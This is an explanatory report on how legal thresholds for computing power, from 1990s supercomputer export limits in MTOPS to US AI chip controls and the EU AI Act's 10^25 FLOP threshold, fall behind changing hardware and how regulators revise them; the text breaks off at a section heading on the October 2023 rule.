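# How rules on AI compute are updated when the hardware changes

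## What compute rules measure and how hardware change breaks them

A compute rule is a legal rule whose application depends on a measured amount of computing power or computation (both usually called "compute"). Each rule has a metric, which is the quantity measured, and a threshold, which is the value above which a duty begins. For example, a chip exporter may have to obtain a licence, or an AI developer may have to test a model and report to a regulator. Governments have applied such rules to exported computers for decades and to AI models since 2023.

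The appeal of using compute as a measure is mostly practical. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) point out that compute is cheap to calculate, that developers can estimate it before training starts, that outsiders such as cloud companies can check it, and that it generally rises with a model's capabilities. They also concede that it is a crude proxy for risk, and would use a compute threshold only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

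A threshold written into law stays the same while hardware changes. One that covered only a handful of exceptional computers when officials chose it may, a few years later, cover ordinary ones or miss a new kind of machine altogether.

### Limits on hardware and limits on training

Compute rules apply either to hardware or to training. Export-control law sets a speed threshold for chips and computers, and exporters need a licence to send anything faster to certain countries. AI law sets a threshold for the total number of operations used to train a model, and developers who exceed it have legal duties.

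The main hardware limit for AI chips is entry 3A090 of the US control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls, created it in 2022 and rewrote it in 2023. The entry uses a metric called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the formula and the thresholds. A chip falls under the strictest paragraph if its TPP is 4,800 or more, which it can reach with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is also covered if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable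 area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more.

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold for training compute of 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition as amended to July 2026. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society at large.

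Nvidia's A100 chip illustrates the difference between the two quantities. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the export threshold. Heim and Koessler calculate that at that speed it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 1,000 of these chips about a year, and longer in practice because no chip sustains its theoretical peak. Chips twice as fast would have double the TPP and finish in half the time, but the training run would still total 10^25 operations.

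New hardware affects a chip limit directly, but it affects a training limit mainly through price. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, that cost falls and more companies can afford to cross the line. Heim and Koessler argue that this changes how many developers the rule covers, not how dangerous a model of a given size is. They suspect that Article 51(3) reflects a misunderstanding when it lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for amending the threshold. Their objection holds if the threshold is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. But under Article 51(3) the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and cheaper computation helps developers advance it, so hardware efficiency is a valid reason to amend them.

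The two families overlap. US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how the order also required reports on clusters of machines capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At that speed a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. BIS has also moved towards regulating total capacity. Its interim final rule of November 2026 (a US rule that takes effect without waiting for public comments) applies to data centres abroad that sell computing power to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP (roughly 2,400 A100s), added up across one data centre or several linked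 ones. The metric is still speed, but it now measures the capacity a customer can use, wherever the chips are located.

### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an *overtaken threshold*. Suppose a rule requires a licence for computers above 1,000 units of speed, and ten years later a school laptop reaches 1,500. The unit still separates fast machines from slow ones, so the rule just needs a new number. Governments have made this repair many times. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* records one instance, when the states that share an export-control list raised the threshold for computers and kept the same metric.

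Training thresholds become outdated in the same way. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the compute used to train the largest models increases tenfold in about twenty months. The American threshold was only ten times the European one. When they wrote in 2024, it was likely that several existing models exceeded the European threshold and that none exceeded the American one.

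People can disagree even about whether a training threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring small companies and university groups within reach of the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler add that regulators should raise a threshold they chose out of caution as they learn which models are harmless. Alternatively, the rule itself can specify how the threshold changes, for instance by setting it at one tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Ansari notes that the AI Act has no such formula. The chip rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected in February 2025 did include a modest version. Chip factories had to presume that an advanced chip was controlled, and a low enough transistor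 count was one way to rebut the presumption. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, BIS set the permitted count in advance at 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Such a schedule saves officials a later decision if they have predicted the industry's pace correctly.

A *stale metric* is a worse problem. If a rule limits how fast a chip does arithmetic, but buyers have begun to choose chips by how fast they fetch data from memory, no limit on arithmetic speed will separate the chips that matter from the rest. The rule then needs a new metric, or at least an additional one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses both measures. It opened case-by-case review to some exports to China, on condition that the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

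Total training operations may no longer indicate what a model can do. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need about 3 × 10^24 next year, and a regulator could keep up by lowering the threshold. At the high end, it would need less than 2 × 10^23, and no regulator could keep up for long. Barnett also points to inference scaling, the practice of letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds capability without adding training operations. Two years earlier, Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to remain incremental. They and Barnett disagree partly because they have different uses for a threshold in mind. Barnett is thinking of an international ban on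 training above a threshold, where one dangerous model below the line defeats the purpose, whereas Heim and Koessler are thinking of a filter for closer scrutiny, which can tolerate some misses.

Replacing a metric takes a lot of work because every number expressed in the old one has to be replaced too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its older measure of computer speed in 2006, its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) had to set new control levels as well as the new formula. Writing a formula also requires decisions that only specialists would think to ask about. In the notes to entry 3A090, BIS had to specify that one multiplication plus one addition counts as two operations, that the longest input determines the bit length, that a chip designed to skip zeros gets no credit for skipping them, and that only certain kinds of transistor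 count toward the area. If any of these points were left vague, a manufacturer could change a chip's score without changing the chip.

The third failure is a *definition gap*. If a rule covers only machines that calculate with digits, and a company starts selling one that calculates with varying voltages, the rule does not cover the new machine, however fast it is, until someone rewords it. Some existing rules could fail this way. Entry 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "digital processing units". The AI Act, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it, defines a floating-point operation as one "involving floating-point numbers". On a literal reading, a developer who trained a model with whole-number arithmetic would add nothing to the total, though a regulator might well contest that reading. Heim and Koessler avoid the problem by counting "operations" of any type, reasoning that floating-point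 arithmetic may not remain dominant in AI training.

The gap can also be in the act a rule covers rather than the device. Export controls on chips began as controls on shipping them, but a company can rent time on a chip in another country without shipping anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access in November 2026, four years after the first AI chip controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives advances in cloud computing as the reason for the rule ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI).

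### Why the repairs grow harder

Changing a threshold leaves the rest of the rule intact, and officials can easily learn that a change is needed, because exporters of ordinary goods who suddenly need licences will complain. Changing the metric requires engineering judgement and new thresholds. Changing the wording requires someone to notice the problem first, and officials are worst at this step because they receive no licence applications or reports for a device outside the definition. They must then describe a technology that may still be changing, without covering harmless products that resemble it.

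Limits on a regulator's legal powers can make a definition even harder to change than a number. The European Commission's *Article 97* lists the provisions under which the Commission may adopt delegated acts, which amend non-essential parts of a law on its own authority. The list includes Article 51(3), which contains the training threshold, but not Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions. A new definition of a floating-point operation would therefore need amending legislation from the European Parliament and the Council, the body of member-state governments. The Commission can still designate an individual model as posing systemic risk by its own decision under Article 51(1)(b), whatever the model's operation count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a number, a formula or a definition in the same kind of rule, so its difficulty is knowing what to write. BIS's *Implementation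 of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed more or less all three at once when it replaced the control paragraphs written a year earlier.

### The procedures for updating

Several procedures exist to keep compute rules current. Some change the rule itself, and others only oblige or prompt somebody to look at it.

| Procedure | Who acts | What may change | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | BIS | Numbers, metrics and wording on the US control list | Drafting and agreement within government; protest afterwards |
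| 0Y521 temporary classification | BIS | Adds an item that the US list lacks | Lapses unless BIS renews or replaces it |
| Section 1758 identification | BIS with other US agencies | Adds "emerging" or "foundational" technologies | Agencies must first settle which technologies qualify |
| Wassenaar Arrangement list | Participating governments | Numbers, metrics and wording on a shared list | Governments must agree, then each amends its own law |
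| Delegated act | European Commission | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators in Article 51 | Expert consultation; time for Parliament or Council to object |
| Review duty | The official whom the law names | Whatever the law lets that official amend | Vague timing; the duty dies with the law |
| Sunset clause | Whoever wrote the rule | Ends a rule or power on a set date | Renewal takes a fresh decision |
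| Advisory committee or horizon-scanning unit | Outside experts or technical staff | Nothing directly | Rule-writers must take up the advice |

Formal delays vary widely. US export law exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) took effect on the day of publication and left 60 days for comments afterwards. A delegated act under the AI Act must wait three months for objections unless Parliament and Council both agree to skip the wait, and either can extend it by three more months. Heim and Koessler think regulators should re-examine a training threshold at least every couple of months, so the objection period alone can last longer than the time between reviews. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states behind the shared export-control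 list, agreed the new computer formula in December 2005, and the American rule followed in April 2006.

### How to tell whether a rule kept pace

The first measurement is the lag, which is the time from the first commercial shipment of new hardware, or the first use of a new method, to the date a rule covering it takes effect. If a chip ships in March 2030 and a rule covering it takes effect in November 2031, the lag is twenty months. When the problem is that ordinary goods now exceed an old threshold, the lag runs from the date those goods go on sale to the date a higher threshold takes effect. A regulator can reduce the lag to zero by setting a threshold above anything yet built, as Executive Order 14110 did.

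A short lag can make a rule look more effective than it is. By November 2031 the manufacturer may be selling a redesigned chip just under the new threshold, so that the revised rule covers a product customers no longer need. The second half of the test is therefore whether the revised rule covered the hardware then on sale, and for how long. A slow revision that stays effective for six years may be more useful than a quick one that stays effective for six months. Enforcement also matters. BIS issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and for the trained parameters of some AI models, in January 2025. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, after twenty-two months in which the rule had restrained nobody.

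## Supercomputer export thresholds, 1990s to 2006

American presidents relaxed the export limit on fast computers seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). In 2006 officials also replaced the metric. The new formula suited the supercomputers of its day, but years later it turned out not to measure most of what an AI chip does.

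### How the old metric rated a computer

The old metric was Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A manufacturer rated each processor at its maximum theoretical speed, then combined the ratings. The rules, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) reprinted them, counted the fastest processor in full and, if the processors shared memory, each of the others at 75%. Four 1,000-MTOPS processors with shared memory therefore had a combined rating of 1,000 + 3 × 750 = 3,250 MTOPS. If the processors had separate memories and passed data over channels, the rate fell in steps from 75% to 30% for any processor beyond the 256th, and slow channels could lower it further.

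From January 1996 the limit also depended on the destination. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes four tiers of countries. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and exports to tier 2 needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially no high-performance computers. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of some 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, where exports needed a licence only above a threshold.

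For these countries, the control list set the speed at which a computer became a controlled item. A licence exception then let exporters ship some controlled computers without applying for a licence, up to a higher speed. In practice this higher limit was the one that mattered to sellers, so the table gives it unless it says otherwise. The table also gives the "notice level", the speed above which a seller had to warn the Commerce Department before shipping. The dates come mostly from a news page of the Bureau of Industry and Security and from *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of the Commerce Department's yearly report on export controls.

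| Decision | Tier 3 threshold (MTOPS) | In force | Ordinary hardware at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian buyers; 2,000 military | January 1996 | – |
| July 1999 | Licence levels raised; notice level from 2,000 to 6,500 | Notice level: January 2000 | Clusters of standard parts at up to about 70,000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian; notice level 12,500 | 10 March 2000; notice level 14 August 2000 | Clusters as in 1999 |
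| 3 August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers; notice level 28,000 | 13 October 2000; notice level 26 February 2001 | Fastest mass-market chip at 3,000 to 4,000; four-chip machine of about 24,000 due that autumn |
| 10 January 2001 | 85,000; notice level 85,000 | 19 January 2001; notice level 20 March 2001 | Eight-chip servers of 26,000 due in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | One maker with a 32-chip server of nearly 190,000 by May |
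| December 2002, by the Wassenaar governments | Control-list level from 28,000 to 190,000 | 10 December 2003 | Some other makers' 32-chip servers due in 2003 or later |
| 3 February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, in the new metric | 24 April 2006 | Small mass-produced servers about to pass 190,000 |

The export threshold rose unevenly from 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every fifteen months. The levels had not changed for three and a half years when the White House revised them in July 1999, as GAO noted that year. The administration then promised to review them every six months, and made three more revisions by January 2001. After January 2002, the tier 3 threshold did not change for four years.

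Some thresholds stayed the same while the main control level rose. One rule required notice to Congress about certain licences for countries that supported terrorism, but exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less. Officials repeatedly overlooked this exemption when they raised the main level, and by 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted, no controlled computer was that slow. Another limit, for exports to the embargoed countries, was still 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s.

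### The duties Congress added

Congress placed duties on exporters and on the President through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997.

An exporter who wanted to send a computer above the notice level to a tier 3 country had to tell the Commerce Department first. The Bureau of Export Administration (renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002) described the procedure in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The bureau passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments within 24 hours. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the notice became a licence application. If none did, the exporter could ship on the eleventh day, and by the end of the following month had to report the buyer's name and address and the computer's serial number.

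The President had to send Congress a report justifying each change of the notice level. The report had to cover at least three matters: how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries, all the potential military uses of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. A related law required GAO to review the proposed changes. The new level took effect only after a waiting period, which was 180 days for the reports of 2000 and 60 days for the report of 19 January 2001, so Congress must have shortened it in between. Removing a country from the tier 3 list required a separate wait of 120 days.

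The wait applied only to the notice level, and the bureau could raise the ceiling of the licence exception at once. When revisions came every few months, a new notice level could be replaced soon after it took effect. The White House announced a level of 28,000 MTOPS on 3 August 2000 and sent its report on 30 August, so the level took effect on 26 February 2001, nearly seven months after the announcement. It lasted 22 days, because the President had already announced a level of 85,000, which took effect on 20 March. If the wait had not been shortened, the 85,000 level would not have taken effect until July.

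The reporting duty gave Congress and GAO reports to check, and much of what is known about how officials chose these numbers comes from those checks. But it also tied the government to one unit, MTOPS. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that the Act required it to use MTOPS and that only a new statute could change that.

### What ordinary machines did to the threshold and the metric

By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 that autumn. Combining several processors in one computer raised the total quickly. In a report that month, the President predicted that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available early in 2001, and the government set the threshold just above that level, at 28,000. According to GAO, the government asked manufacturers which processors they would be mass-producing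 within six months and treated those as uncontrollable.

Clusters made the thresholds look irrelevant. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers, linked by a network, that work on the same problem, and none of its parts needed a licence. An advisory committee of the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. That was two and a half times the threshold the President announced in August 2000. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, and found that another Indian facility, which the Commerce Department had publicly listed as a proliferation risk, was advertising its own cluster design.

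Officials disagreed about how far clusters could replace supercomputers. Staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that people worldwide had the skill to build clusters, but that running one was harder than building it. Operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between machines, disks and archives, by hand if no vendor supplied the software. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of stand-alone systems from American vendors. According to GAO, two offices in the department thought that clusters had made the controls ineffective, while two others thought that the controls still worked.

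CTP was also an inaccurate measure of performance. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or how well the parts of a machine were connected. In December 1997, a meeting of officials, manufacturers and academics found that a computer's delivered performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. CTP also counted arithmetic on short numbers, which every cheap processor could by then do in bulk because manufacturers had added special instructions for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security later wrote that this could overstate a machine's capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. Meanwhile, CTP arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. These machines mattered most to the military, and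 the government most wanted to keep them from being exported.

Raising the threshold could not solve this problem, so the advisory committee looked for other measures. It considered counting processors, so that officials would not have to update the limit each time chips got faster, but found that the industry could not agree on what a processor was. It rejected electrical power as a measure because two equally fast computers could score differently if they were packaged differently. A standard benchmark looked more promising, but the result changed with the operating system, and computer designers might have found ways around it.

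Some of the proposals that GAO collected would have updated the threshold automatically. Sandia National Laboratory suggested tying it to the performance of American processors that had entered mass production in the previous 180 days. Others suggested controlling any computer fast enough for the Top500, a list of the world's most powerful computers that two universities update twice a year. Experts doubted that the sales data would be reliable, and one official objected that a sales index had nothing to do with national security. That objection is reasonable, but the government's existing method also had little to do with national security.

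None of the committee's three alternatives dealt with clusters, and CTP remained the measure for computers until 2006. This was partly because American law helped keep the metric in the international Wassenaar list, which then became a reason to keep it in American rules. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar governments drop the MTOPS limit on computers. The United States refused, in part because the 1998 Act obliged it to use MTOPS. Three years later, some American exporters asked for controls based on the buyer and the intended use instead of CTP. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Computer Technology and Software Eligible for Export Under License Exception* (2004) that the Wassenaar list used CTP and the United States would keep to its agreements.

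### Following the market, or staying enforceable

The increase to 190,000 MTOPS is the best evidence that these revisions simply gave exporters what they asked for instead of keeping the rule effective. The review behind it began with a letter from an alliance of computer companies. Industry representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be sold in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would take the sales if the threshold wasn't raised. The President's report repeated the forecast and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was producing such a server. The others planned to produce one later or had no plans to, because software and customers were lacking. IT World Canada reported that Hewlett-Packard, the biggest backer of Itanium, had yet to release a server with more than 16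 of the chips.

The Commerce Department did not use its formal procedure for checking whether foreign firms could supply a product. Its officials first told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later said that they lacked the resources. Defense officials said the 190,000 threshold was "driven by the market" and by what the administration believed it could control, not by what the computers could do for a foreign military. By the Defense Department's figures, computers at or below that speed met 98% of its needs.

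*High Performance Computers* argues that a control works only if the threshold is above what a risky buyer can get elsewhere. Officials can track expensive machines from a few manufacturers, but not cheap ones that many firms mass-produce. Requiring licences for the cheap machines burdens honest sellers without stopping anyone. The State Department defended the 2002 decision on this ground. It conceded that the President's report had gaps, but held that high-performance computers could not be controlled effectively because clusters could do the great majority of the same work. It pointed out that Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to networks of ordinary machines.

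The two sides disagreed about how much it mattered to inconvenience foreign weapons programmes. GAO replied that clusters take time and effort to run, which a higher threshold would spare those programmes. It cited a 2001 Energy Department review, which found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear designers. The tier 3 threshold was already 85,000 MTOPS. The State Department answered that designers could do nearly all of this work on uncontrolled computers, only a little more slowly. GAO complained that neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had cited any analysis of what the faster machines would add to a foreign military.

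For the 2000 revisions, the enforcement argument seems the better one, because the machines in question were months away and clusters had already passed the new level. The 2002 revision is harder to defend on the grounds given in the President's report. It raised the threshold before the hardware meant to justify the increase had reached the market. Waiting a year would have done little harm, because in 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. The spread of clusters might have justified the increase, but the report's case did not rest on it.

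### The 2004 review and the new formula

In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments reviewed how the government used its supercomputers and how the machines performed on benchmark tests. The Defense Department later told GAO that the review covered 94 systems used for military and nuclear research. The reviewers wanted a measure that would separate vector machines and other specialised systems from racks of commodity processors. They chose the rate of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientific simulation relies on. Because the measure counted only 64-bit operations, instructions that work on shorter numbers no longer inflated a machine's rating.

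The resulting metric is Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT), that is, trillions of weighted floating-point operations per second. For a computer with *n* processors,

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit additions and multiplications, which is the number completed per clock cycle times the cycles per second. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights roughly reflect how much of its theoretical speed each kind of processor delivered on real work. To count as a vector processor, a chip needs at least two vector units and at least eight vector registers (small stores for rows of numbers) that hold 64 or more elements each.

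A computer might have 100 ordinary processors, each running at 2 billion cycles per second and completing four 64-bit operations per cycle. Each processor then performs 8 billion operations per second, or 0.008 teraflops. The computer's APP is 100 × 0.3 × 0.008 = 0.24 WT, well under the new limit of 0.75 WT. It would need 313 such processors to exceed the limit, or 105 vector processors of the same speed.

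Under the new formula, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), exporters were not to add together processors connected by a local network or by any link that relied on software, so an ordinary cluster had no combined APP. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops partly by citing Chinese clusters of commodity parts that already appeared on the Top500 list. The limit still applied to machines whose processors were joined by specially designed hardware, and few firms could build such machines.

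Officials also had to convert the other limits on computers, though a few entries in the electronics part of the control list went on using CTP. For the limits that only the United States applied, officials found a chip whose CTP matched the old number, calculated its APP and rounded up. There was no fixed ratio between CTP and APP, so the result depended on the chip. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS in one provision became 0.003 WT, while a looser limit of 28,000 MTOPS in another became the stricter of the two, at 0.002 WT.

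The replacement came more than eight years after the problem was documented at the 1997 meeting, and five years and four months after GAO called for a new approach. Part of the delay came from misjudging what other countries would accept. In 2002 the State Department told GAO that a measure based on adjusted floating-point speed would have the same faults as MTOPS and be unacceptable to the Wassenaar governments. The United States proposed the 0.75 WT level to those governments in April 2005, and they agreed that December.

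### What the President's 2006 report left out

The 1998 Act still applied, so on 3 February 2006 the President sent Congress a justification for the threshold, which was now stated in weighted teraflops (WT). GAO found in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that the justification fell short on all three required subjects.

Officials had collected plenty of data on foreign availability but could not show how they got from the data to 0.75 rather than some other number. They had relied on the Top500 list, whose entries come from a questionnaire, and could not document that they had checked it. The report gave selected examples of military uses. It did not mention that officials had identified 15 computer models that would no longer need review in at least some configurations. It also omitted that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers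 since 2002, with extensive conditions, and that 28 of them could now go to countries such as China without a licence or conditions. The report did not assess what this would mean for national security.

The Commerce Department defended the Top500 as the most complete record available and said the government had compared it with test results from similar American machines. The Defense Department said a full list of military uses was impractical because there were too many uses and the technology changed too fast. It added that computers last three to six years, so many of the 29 were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine too old for the Pentagon might still be useful to others, and that the administration had never told Congress the duty was impractical or asked to be released from it.

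GAO had made similar criticisms of the earlier justifications. In 2000, for instance, the President's report covered 22 military applications, although the government had a study that listed 172 at or below the new threshold. Having to justify a change never stopped a president from raising the threshold, but it left a public record of how weak the reasoning was. GAO recognised that APP answered its earlier call to replace MTOPS as the metric, but it did not assess whether APP was the best replacement.

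### APP and graphics processors

In 2006 the control list still treated graphics chips as display equipment. A separate entry rated them by how fast they could draw three-dimensional vectors, and the APP formula excluded processors that could only serve a display. The chips that later trained AI models came from the same product line, but their buyers wanted them for arithmetic, mostly at low precision. CTP had counted low-precision operations, but APP left them out because they mattered little for the supercomputers of 2006.

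The formula leaves out much of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. According to Nvidia's specification, its 64-bit rate is 9.7 trillion per second with its standard circuits and 19.5 trillion with its matrix circuits, and even the higher figure is only a sixteenth of the 16-bit rate. At the non-vector weight of 0.3, these 64-bit rates give an APP of 2.9 to 5.9 WT.

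Still, a computer containing just one A100 would have scored roughly four to eight times the 2006 threshold of 0.75 WT. The Wassenaar governments raised that threshold several times in the following years, and by the time the A100 appeared, a single chip fell well below it. Both the higher threshold and the narrow metric therefore helped keep the A100 under the limit. The metric alone would have exempted a chip designed without 64-bit arithmetic, because the formula sets the rate of such a processor at zero. A computer made entirely of these processors has an APP of zero, however many it contains and however quickly they train a model.

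Nvidia announced the A100 in May 2020, when the chip was already shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security first controlled chips of this kind 29 months later, in October 2022, using a metric that counts operations on short numbers.

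## US AI chip controls revised by interim final rule, 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued seven major rules on AI chips. Only one, in October 2023, was mainly a response to new hardware. The others set up the controls, extended them to more products, places and companies, or relaxed them to help trade. When the next chip that posed a problem for the controls appeared, BIS sent its manufacturer a letter instead of changing the published formula.

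### From draft to correction

An interim final rule starts as a draft that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) circulates inside the government. The Government Accountability Office found that the Commerce Department worked with six other agencies to develop and enforce the early chip rules. The White House budget office also reviews any draft that counts as significant under a 1993 executive order. BIS does not always write the rule itself. It announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

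Drafts are confidential, but news of them leaks. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said officials might share the 2026 rule with industry as early as September. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) said Reuters had reported on 12 November, days before the release, that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres.

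The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next releases the text, usually a few days before it is printed in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. The early copy is not authoritative, and BIS noted on its copy of the October 2023 rule that the printed version would prevail if the two differed. An early summary of that rule in National Law Review (2023) gave the effective date as 16 November, but the printed rule gave 17 November.

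| Rule | Released | In force | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 for chips | China policy, and AI chips that older controls missed |
| Revised chip formula | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | Chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit under the limit |
| Memory controls | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024 | China's efforts to build its own AI chips |
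| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 13 January 2025; most duties from 15 May | Diversion, and a wish to steer where data centres go |
| Chip-factory checks | 15 January 2025 | 16 January 2025 | Diversion through chip factories |
| H200 licensing | 13 January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | Trade policy |
| Remote access | 16 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | Chip rental abroad, and diversion |

BIS told GAO that it takes public comments only after releasing a rule, partly to prevent stockpiling, because a proposal open for comment would have given Chinese buyers months to order the chips BIS meant to restrict. Outsiders can therefore influence only the next rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chip makers' trade body, filed its comments on the first chip controls on 13 January 2023, when the controls had been in force for twelve weeks (SIA 2023). BIS answered the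 industry's comments nine months later, in the October 2023 rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually corrects these rules after issuing them. It amended the technical notes to the October 2023 formula in April 2024. Its chip-factory rule of January 2025 amended the memory rule it had issued six weeks earlier, and it corrected the factory rule in February. A later amendment by BIS (2026), due for publication on 9 April 2026, extended a 13 April deadline in the same factory provisions, so companies learned of the extension in the last week before that deadline.

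An interim final rule stays in force until BIS replaces or withdraws it, and the export statute exempts it from most ordinary judicial review. BIS can also skip public comments altogether, as it did when it issued the January 2026 rule as a final rule with immediate effect.

BIS can move faster still by telling a single company, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter, that a product needs a licence from that day on. BIS doesn't publish these letters, and the public usually learns of them when a listed company has to warn its investors.

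### October 2022: speed and bandwidth together

The chip controls began with such a letter. In August 2022 Nvidia told investors that the government now required licences to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 to China. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both arithmetic speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips.

The October rule turned this description into entry 3A090. A chip needed a licence for China if its speed score, which BIS now calls TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting its memory. The rule included the bandwidth condition because developers spread a large model over many chips, which must keep sending each other intermediate results, and a slow link leaves fast chips idle.

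Officials had in effect set the limits around one product, the A100. Its speed score of 4,992 was 4% above the speed limit, and its link bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly at the bandwidth limit.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, Nvidia could avoid the rule by lowering either, and it chose to lower the link speed. The A800, which Nvidia confirmed in November 2022, was an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said production had begun in the third quarter of that year, so the substitute was ready almost as soon as the rule was. The H800 followed in March 2023, with a link of 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. It was as fast as the H100 for AI arithmetic, and its speed score was more than three times the licence threshold, but it could be exported to China without a licence.

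The slower link hindered Chinese developers but did not stop them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using methods it had designed partly to reduce traffic between chips. The H800 had by then needed a licence for over a year, but the requirement did not affect chips already delivered.

### October 2023: performance density

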